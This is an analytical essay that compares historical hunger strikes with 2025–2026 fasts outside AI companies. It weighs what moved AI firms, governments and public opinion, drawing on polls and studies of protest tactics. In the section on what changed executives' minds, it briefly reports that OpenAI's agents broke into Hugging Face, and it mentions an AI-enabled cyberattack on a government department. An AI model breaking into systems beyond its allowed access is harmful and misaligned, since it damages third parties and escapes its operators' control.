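Marion Wallace Dunlop, a British artist, began the first suffragette hunger strike in July 1909. A court had jailed her for printing a passage from the Bill of Rights on a wall in Parliament, and she refused to eat unless the prison treated her as a political prisoner. The authorities released her after 91 hours. Other suffragettes copied her, and it began to seem that any of them could shorten her sentence by not eating.

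The government started force-feeding strikers that September. This prevented deaths but turned a voluntary sacrifice into unequal harm. Walter Russell Mead, quoted by History News Network (2006), said the force-feeding was as shocking as the starving, and according to the article, it also made the women more famous. In 1910 the government gave suffragettes some of the privileges of political prisoners, but not the status.

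In April 1913 Parliament passed a law, known as the Cat and Mouse Act, that let prisons release a striker who was dangerously weak and take her back once she had recovered. Emmeline Pankhurst, who led the militant campaign, received a three-year sentence that month and had served only about six weeks of it when war broke out in August 1914. Running prisons this way was humiliating, but the government avoided both a death in custody and formally giving in. Hundreds of women and some men went on hunger strike between 1909 and 1914, and none died, according to Connell.

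Women over 30 who met a property qualification got the vote in 1918, more than three years after the hunger strikes had stopped. By then the war had changed many politicians' minds, and large law-abiding groups had been campaigning for decades. The strikes clearly won early releases and publicity, but their contribution to winning the vote is much harder to separate from these other causes.

The tactic spread quickly. Gandhi was in the audience when Dunlop spoke after her release, according to the University at Buffalo (2020). Connell says that Irish republicans borrowed the hunger strike from the suffrage movement.

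### Two fasts in India, 1932 and 1952

Delmas notes that Gandhi regarded prison hunger strikes as blackmail and his own fasts as appeals to the conscience of fellow Indians. But Gandhi admitted that his 1918 fast had put unfair pressure on the mill owners, several of whom were his friends. His 1932 fast makes the distinction even harder to maintain.

In August 1932 the British government announced that Dalits, then called untouchables, would elect some legislators in separate constituencies. Gandhi thought this would divide Hindus permanently. He was in prison near Poona, and on 20 September he began a fast that he intended to continue until he died or the government withdrew the plan. Ministers had already said they would accept any alternative that the Indian communities agreed on. The pressure therefore fell on B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalits' most important leader, who wanted the separate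 constituencies and had reason to fear that Hindus would attack Dalits if Gandhi died.

Ambedkar gave way on 24 September. Under the agreement, Dalits got roughly twice as many reserved seats but lost the separate constituencies. The British government accepted the agreement two days later, and Gandhi ended his fast. It was among the quickest of the famous fasts to succeed, and Ambedkar later condemned it as coercion of people who were in no position to refuse. A successful fast can show that the striker has a powerful following without showing that the demand is right.

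Potti Sreeramulu, a follower of Gandhi, began fasting in Madras as a free man on 19 October 1952. He wanted the Indian government to create a separate state for Telugu speakers, which would include the city of Madras. The prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, wrote privately in early December that he was unmoved and intended to ignore the fast. Sreeramulu died on 15 December, on the 58th day. Crowds attacked trains and government buildings across the Telugu districts, and police killed several people. Four days after the death, Nehru announced that the government would create an Andhra State. It was formed in October 1953, without Madras.

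Sreeramulu's fast failed while he was alive, and the riots after his death seem to have changed Nehru's mind. People rioted because they already wanted the state. Telugu politicians had campaigned for it for about 40 years. Nehru's party had long accepted the principle of language-based states, and it had done badly in the region's elections earlier in 1952. Another man had fasted for the same cause in 1951 and stopped after 35 days without getting the state.

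### The Irish republican prisoners of 1981

Between 1913 and 1922 about 10,000 Irish republican prisoners went on hunger strike, by Connell's count, and at least seven died as a direct result. In the 1981 strike at the Maze prison in Northern Ireland, ten of the 23 strikers died.

The prisoners belonged to the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and a smaller armed group. They wanted to wear their own clothes, avoid prison work, mix freely, have more visits and letters, and regain the time off their sentences they had lost through earlier protests. These demands amounted to political status, which the British government had abolished for new prisoners in 1976. Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013) explains that the men started at different times to keep up the pressure for longer. Their leader, Bobby Sands, began on 1 March, won a seat in the British Parliament on 9 April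 and died on 5 May after 66 days.

Margaret Thatcher's government was responsible for the prisoners and could have met their demands without anyone else's agreement. The strikers also had a disciplined organisation and worldwide attention. She still refused, because she thought political status would legitimise the IRA's killings, and most British voters supported her. The strike collapsed when families began asking doctors to treat men who had lost consciousness, and ended on 3 October.

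Waging Nonviolence says that the Crown made no concessions, which is true of the strike itself, but three days after it ended the government let all prisoners wear their own clothes. Over the next few years the prisoners won much of what else they had demanded in practice. The deaths also brought the IRA new recruits and more sympathetic coverage abroad, and Sands's election victory encouraged its political allies to contest elections. Whether the 1981 strike succeeded depends on whether it is judged by the demands won in October, conditions in the prison a few years later, or its effect on the whole conflict.

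### Fasts by people who were free

In February 1968 Cesar Chavez, who led a union of Californian farm workers, stopped eating for 25 days. His members had been on strike against grape growers for more than two years, and some were starting to talk about violence. Chavez wanted them to recommit to nonviolence, and they had good reason to care whether he lived. He demanded nothing from the growers. Thousands came to see him end the fast on 10 March with Senator Robert Kennedy beside him. The main growers signed contracts in 1970, after a national boycott had cut their sales. In 1972 Chavez fasted for 24 days against an Arizona law that restricted farm workers' strikes and boycotts, but the law stayed in force.

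The earlier hunger strike closest in cause to the AI strikers' is the Fast for Life. On 6 August 1983, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, about a dozen people in Oakland, Paris and Bonn began an open-ended fast against the nuclear arms race. Like the AI strikers, they feared that a technology might kill nearly everyone, and they were asking rivals to stop. Their movement was far bigger, and around a million people had marched for disarmament in New York the year before. They gave up the fast after about 40 days without any government changing its policy. No government could have ended the race alone, and none was responsible for the fasters' welfare.

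Young climate activists in Berlin had more success with a smaller demand. On 30 August 2021 a handful of them began a hunger strike near the German parliament. They wanted a public conversation with the three main candidates for chancellor before the election on 26 September, and a citizens' assembly on climate policy. The candidates offered to talk privately after the election. By the last week only two strikers were left, and on 25 September they stopped drinking as well. Olaf Scholz, who was leading in the polls, then promised them a public conversation, and they ended the strike after 27 days.

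Scholz held the meeting in November. It changed no policy, and the two strikers went on to help found Last Generation, a group known for blocking roads. In 2024 other activists fasted in Berlin, one of them for about three months, to get Scholz to state how serious the climate crisis was. He refused. He had less to lose by refusing this time, because no federal election was due for more than a year, and making the statement would have meant admitting that his own government was doing too little.

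A group of New York taxi drivers won something more substantial. They owed enormous sums on loans for their taxi permits, and in October 2021 they began a hunger strike outside City Hall for debt relief. Grasso's *Starving for Justice* is about this strike. After 15 days, the city and the largest lender agreed to cut the loans, with the city guaranteeing repayment. The drivers had a union, allies in Congress and a specific financial plan that the city could afford. The city had also profited from selling the permits at inflated prices, so many people already thought it was partly to blame.

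### How the AI strikes compare

These cases are famous, and so hardly typical, but four conditions recur in the successful ones. Someone was clearly responsible for the striker, through custody or some other tie. The target could grant the demand without waiting for anyone else. The striker had an organised following, and the target feared an audience that was watching.

A hunger strike does not have to be huge to succeed. Shwaikh and Gould describe a strike in 2004 by about 9,000 Palestinians in Israeli prisons, who were divided and won nothing in 19 days. In 2012 about 2,000 prisoners from all the political factions went on strike for 28 days, and Israel agreed to end long-term solitary confinement and allow family visits from Gaza. Shwaikh and Gould attribute the difference to unity, though Egypt also helped negotiate the 2012 agreement.

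| Fast | Was the target answerable for the striker? | Could the target grant the demand alone? | Organised following | Audience the target feared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suffragettes, 1909–14 | Yes, in prison | Political status yes, the vote no | Large | Press and public | Early releases, some privileges |
| Gandhi, 1932 | Yes, in prison | Yes, once Ambedkar agreed | Very large | Gandhi's followers | Main demand met in 6 days |
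| Sreeramulu, 1952 | No | Yes | Large | Telugu voters and crowds | State created after his death |
| Chavez, 1968 | His members felt so | Yes | Large | None needed | Members recommitted to nonviolence |
| Irish prisoners, 1981 | Yes, in prison | Yes | Large | Foreign opinion, but not enough | Partial concessions after ten deaths |
| Fast for Life, 1983 | No | No | Large | Voters, weakly | Nothing |
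| Berlin, 2021 | No | Meeting yes, policy no | Small | Voters the next day | A public meeting |
| Reichstadter, 2025 | No | Only by giving up most of its business | Very small | Perhaps its staff | No public reply |
| Trazzi and Sheremet, 2025 | No | Yes, a conditional promise | Very small | Perhaps its staff | No direct reply |
| Callender, 2026 | No | Product warning yes, treaty no | Small | Perhaps staff and investors | No condition met by 2 December |

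The London strike most closely resembles the one in Berlin in 2021. In both, a few people with no mass movement asked a powerful man for words rather than a change of policy. Callender's demand for a warning on Anthropic's products is similar, although a warning would harm the company more than a meeting harmed Scholz. However, the Berlin strikers had an election as a deadline, and Scholz would have taken a small risk at the polls the next day if he had put off answering them. Demis Hassabis faced no such deadline, and the most obvious one for Callender, Anthropic's share sale, had just passed.

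Reichstadter's main demand is more like that of the Fast for Life, because both faced a prisoner's dilemma. A fast does nothing to solve that problem, however much sympathy it attracts.

The comparison between prisoners and hunger strikers outside an AI company fails almost completely. Prison authorities who ignore a hunger striker will have to explain a death in their custody, while a company can accurately say that the person outside is free to eat. The company doesn't need force-feeding or a Cat and Mouse Act. Some people would still hold it responsible for a death, as old Irish law would have, but many others would blame the striker or the movement.

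The AI strikers may have one advantage over most of the others. A frontier company depends on a few thousand researchers who would be hard to replace, and some of them already share the strikers' fears. In Biggs's terms, these researchers are potential supporters inside the target, and a stranger's sacrifice might make them feel they should do something too. Chavez's 1968 fast is the most useful precedent because he was trying to move people already on his side. But his members knew him and had followed him for years, while most of Anthropic's staff know Callender only from passing him on the way to work.

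Nothing in these earlier strikes suggests that a death would make up for what the pause campaign lacks. Sreeramulu's death brought concessions because people across his region already wanted what he was asking for and were ready to riot. The ten men who died in the 1981 strike had an armed movement behind them, but the government still did not give in while the strike lasted.

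## Whether protest has moved AI companies, governments or the public

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed Dario Amodei's call to pace AI development on 12 September 2026, about a year after the first hunger strikes outside AI companies. The call was much weaker than what Guido Reichstadter had asked for, and a lot else happened in that year that could have influenced the executives, though a supporter of the strikers might see the endorsements as a delayed success.

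### What else could have changed the executives' minds

Axios dates several of the rival causes:

- 7 April 2026: Anthropic reveals that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, has found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades.
- 4 June: Anthropic calls for a coordinated pause mechanism.
- 21 July: OpenAI admits that its agents broke into Hugging Face.
- Late July: Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier".
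- 8 September: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning.
- 3 November: Americans vote in the midterm elections, which companies and politicians had been anticipating all summer.

No executive, employee or legislator seems to have publicly named a march or a hunger strike as a reason for changing position. Protest was not one of the two reasons Amodei gave for changing his mind. Sam Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first he had felt "viscerally", and later said developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

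Executives' silence about hunger strikes is weak evidence that the strikes had no effect, because crediting a striker would invite more of them. Coxon had no such motive for silence after resigning, and he too pointed to the Hugging Face attack. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that warning shots like that attack had made pacing agreements between American companies more feasible.

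The timing also gives little support to the claim that the hunger strikes influenced AI leaders. In January 2026, four months after Reichstadter sat outside his office, Amodei still thought a slowdown was impossible. Demis Hassabis's hesitant answer at Davos that month fits the claim better, but it may only have reflected a view he already held.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Within days the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Evan Hubinger,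 who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published his essay four days after Coxon resigned. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the essay repeats Coxon's diagnosis without naming him, but does not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Amodei had already signed the employees' statement in July, and four days is not long to work out a three-step plan. Coxon therefore probably influenced when the essay appeared, and how warmly Amodei's rivals received it, more than what Amodei believed.

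Coxon is the kind of employee Reichstadter hoped to reach when he talked about finding ten people of integrity at Anthropic, but there is no sign that a protester reached him. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he describes reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, noticing when safety researchers left OpenAI, and watching AI improve at mathematics much faster than he had expected. A friend once tried and failed to talk him out of pretraining work.

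He says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Researchers at safety nonprofits quickly spread his posts, and some AI boosters called the whole episode a coordinated plot. Even if the publicity was coordinated, Hubinger and others chose to agree with him under their own names.

Resigning in public is also a form of protest. If we count it, protest did help to move the companies in September, but the protester was someone who had built the models. A protester from outside the companies can show that he is sincere, but he can't report what researchers say to one another in private.

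### Evidence that would separate the causes

Drafts of Amodei's essay, or internal messages from before 8 September, would show what he had decided before Coxon resigned. Researchers could also survey employees anonymously about what changed their minds and when, which would test Michaël Trazzi's claim that he had support inside DeepMind.

Comparing companies is of limited use for judging whether protest moved them. Trazzi chose a demand that he thought Hassabis might accept, so DeepMind would probably have looked more cooperative than Meta even if nobody had fasted outside it. And Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay although no one had held a hunger strike at xAI.

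Protest might also have mattered by making people readier to react when something went wrong. *Go mobilize* (2023), a study of the European campaign against genetically modified crops, describes trigger events that shifted opinion while protesters were ready to make use of them. Something similar may have happened with AI in the summer of 2026, but it would be hard to prove because nobody can know how that summer would have gone without the campaigners.

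### When people joined the campaigns

PauseAI's recruitment figures suggest that news drove protest more than the reverse. The Guardian reported in early October 2026, in an article that Formosa Deportiva reposted, that the group's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The doubling implies about 50 sign-ups in an ordinary week before the summer, so the week of Coxon's warning brought in nearly 14 times as many.

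PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which may account for some of the increase. The figures come from PauseAI itself, and signing up is easy. Still, one of the activists in the article, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, said that the rogue agents and then Coxon's resignation had led her to join Pull the Plug. She soon helped disrupt a technology industry dinner.

Turnout has grown as well. About 300 people marched in London in February, and roughly 1,000 joined PauseAI's British branch there on 21 November, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026). The campaigners can take some credit for this, since alarmed people need something to join. PauseAI could help show whether the hunger strikes contributed by publishing its weekly sign-ups for September 2025. If sign-ups barely rose during the strikes, it would be hard to argue that fasting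 recruits many people.

### Signs of influence on governments

The evidence is thin. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that volunteers met their members of the European Parliament after a training weekend, and that the group hoped to work with one of them, Brando Benifei, on rules for AI that companies use internally. The meetings show that campaigners can get access to legislators, but no law has changed as a result.

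Quiet lobbying has a better record than protest. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits an insider strategy with results including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Such gains can be fragile, though. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Protest in Britain has increased recently. Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact nine days after 1,000 people marched in November, but ETV Bharat links his call for regulation to a cyberattack carried out with AI on the government department that pays benefits, which seems a more likely reason than the march.

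### Public opinion before and after the protests

Most Americans wanted to slow AI down two years before anyone went on hunger strike. In August 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, and found that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up (Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*). A month later, 63 per cent of 1,118 voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence (Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*).

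Coxon did not create the majority for a pause either. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 68 per cent of the more than 1,300 likely voters it surveyed supported the Sanders–Casar bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported the result the day after he resigned, so the firm must have done nearly all of the interviews before his warning spread.

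Reuters and Ipsos have asked one question repeatedly, which makes it better for measuring change. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent by 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll sampled 1,277 people, and if the August sample was about as large, chance alone could explain the rise. Coxon's warning did not obviously change many people's view of AI, even though 69 per cent said they had followed the news about companies wanting a slowdown. It may have made people who were already worried care more, but this question does not measure that.

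### How the wording changes the answer

The table below adds two polls. The Los Angeles Times reported the AP-NORC poll in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and Public First conducted the other for Politico in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. The questions are paraphrased.

| Pollster, date and sample | Choice offered | Slow, pause or ban | Other side |
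| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, August 2023, 1,001 US voters | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72% | 8% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026, over 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026, US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% | 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026, 1,277 US adults | Slowing down would be good or bad | 55% | 13% |
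| Public First, 13–15 September 2026, over 2,000 people in each of six countries | AI is advanced enough and needs a pause, or developers should continue because of the benefits | 45–51% | 31–40% |

Support for a pause is lowest in the only question that mentions what people would give up. Data for Progress told people that the pause would last until there were rules, and apparently did not mention any drawback. Campaigners could honestly quote the 68 per cent, and opponents the 45 per cent.

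Poll results also depend on whether pollsters offer a milder option. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely, many more wanted to slow it down, and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

Mentioning China does not always reduce support for caution. Reuters and Ipsos found that 73 per cent thought safe development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 per cent put staying ahead first. But almost half of Trump's voters told Public First that the country should not fall behind even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. A person can want both a slower pace and an American lead, and a pause that China also joined might provide both. None of the questions in the table describes such a pause, so these polls provide little evidence about support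 for it.

### Do radical tactics help the moderates?

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested disruptive protest in six experiments, published in 2020 as *The Activist's Dilemma*. Participants read about protesters for various causes who used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five, mainly because people identified less with the protesters. The dilemma in the title is that the same tactics can be effective at attracting attention.

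But people who dislike a radical group may think better of moderate groups in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this on 2,772 people in two experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Some participants first read about a group that held marches and teach-ins, and others about one that damaged property or used or advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group.

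| Support for the moderate group | After reading about radical tactics | After reading about moderate tactics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal rights experiment | 5.25 | 5.01 |
| Climate experiment | 73.15 | 69.31 |

The two experiments used different scales, but the gain in both was small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal rights experiment, the group with radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Radical demands, unlike radical tactics, made no clear difference to support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them.

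In a 2024 paper in *Nature Sustainability*, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Support for climate policies did not change noticeably. The study had no control group, so something else in the news could have affected both awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth.

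For AI, this research is most relevant to Stop AI's blockades, which might make PauseAI look more reasonable. But PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, expects the opposite. He told the Guardian that direct action was "extremely counterproductive" and would let the companies portray the whole movement as criminals. Simpson and colleagues agree that the benefit could shrink if opponents persuaded the public that the groups were one. Fournes has reason to worry, since Mauro Lubrano told Goldman after the attack on Altman's home that such groups were easy to conflate.

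A hunger strike harms nobody except the striker, so it probably repels fewer people than a blockade, but for the same reason it may do less to make a march look moderate. If the finding about demands holds for AI, Reichstadter's more extreme demand would not have been enough to make Trazzi's look reasonable. Researchers could settle some of this cheaply by having people read about a fast, a blockade or a march before asking them about PauseAI.

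### Which message gets people to act

Researchers have begun to test messages about AI, but not yet the effects of hunger strikes. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, then reported how willing they were to act. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

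American polling is consistent with this. In an October poll reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH), 33 per cent saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, but 73 per cent saw a high risk of it hacking secure systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. In Scotland, a rural conservation charity that opposes data centres told the Guardian that its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000.

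Yet Coxon's warning was about extinction, and it brought PauseAI its best week by far. Both results could be right if a small minority responds strongly to that message, since 681 volunteers is a tiny fraction of the people who saw his posts. It probably also helped that the warning came from an Anthropic researcher. Elliot Callender wants Anthropic to print "AI might kill everyone" on its products. If the British trial is right, most customers who read it would do very little. The warning might have more effect coming from the company that makes the product, but no one has tested that.
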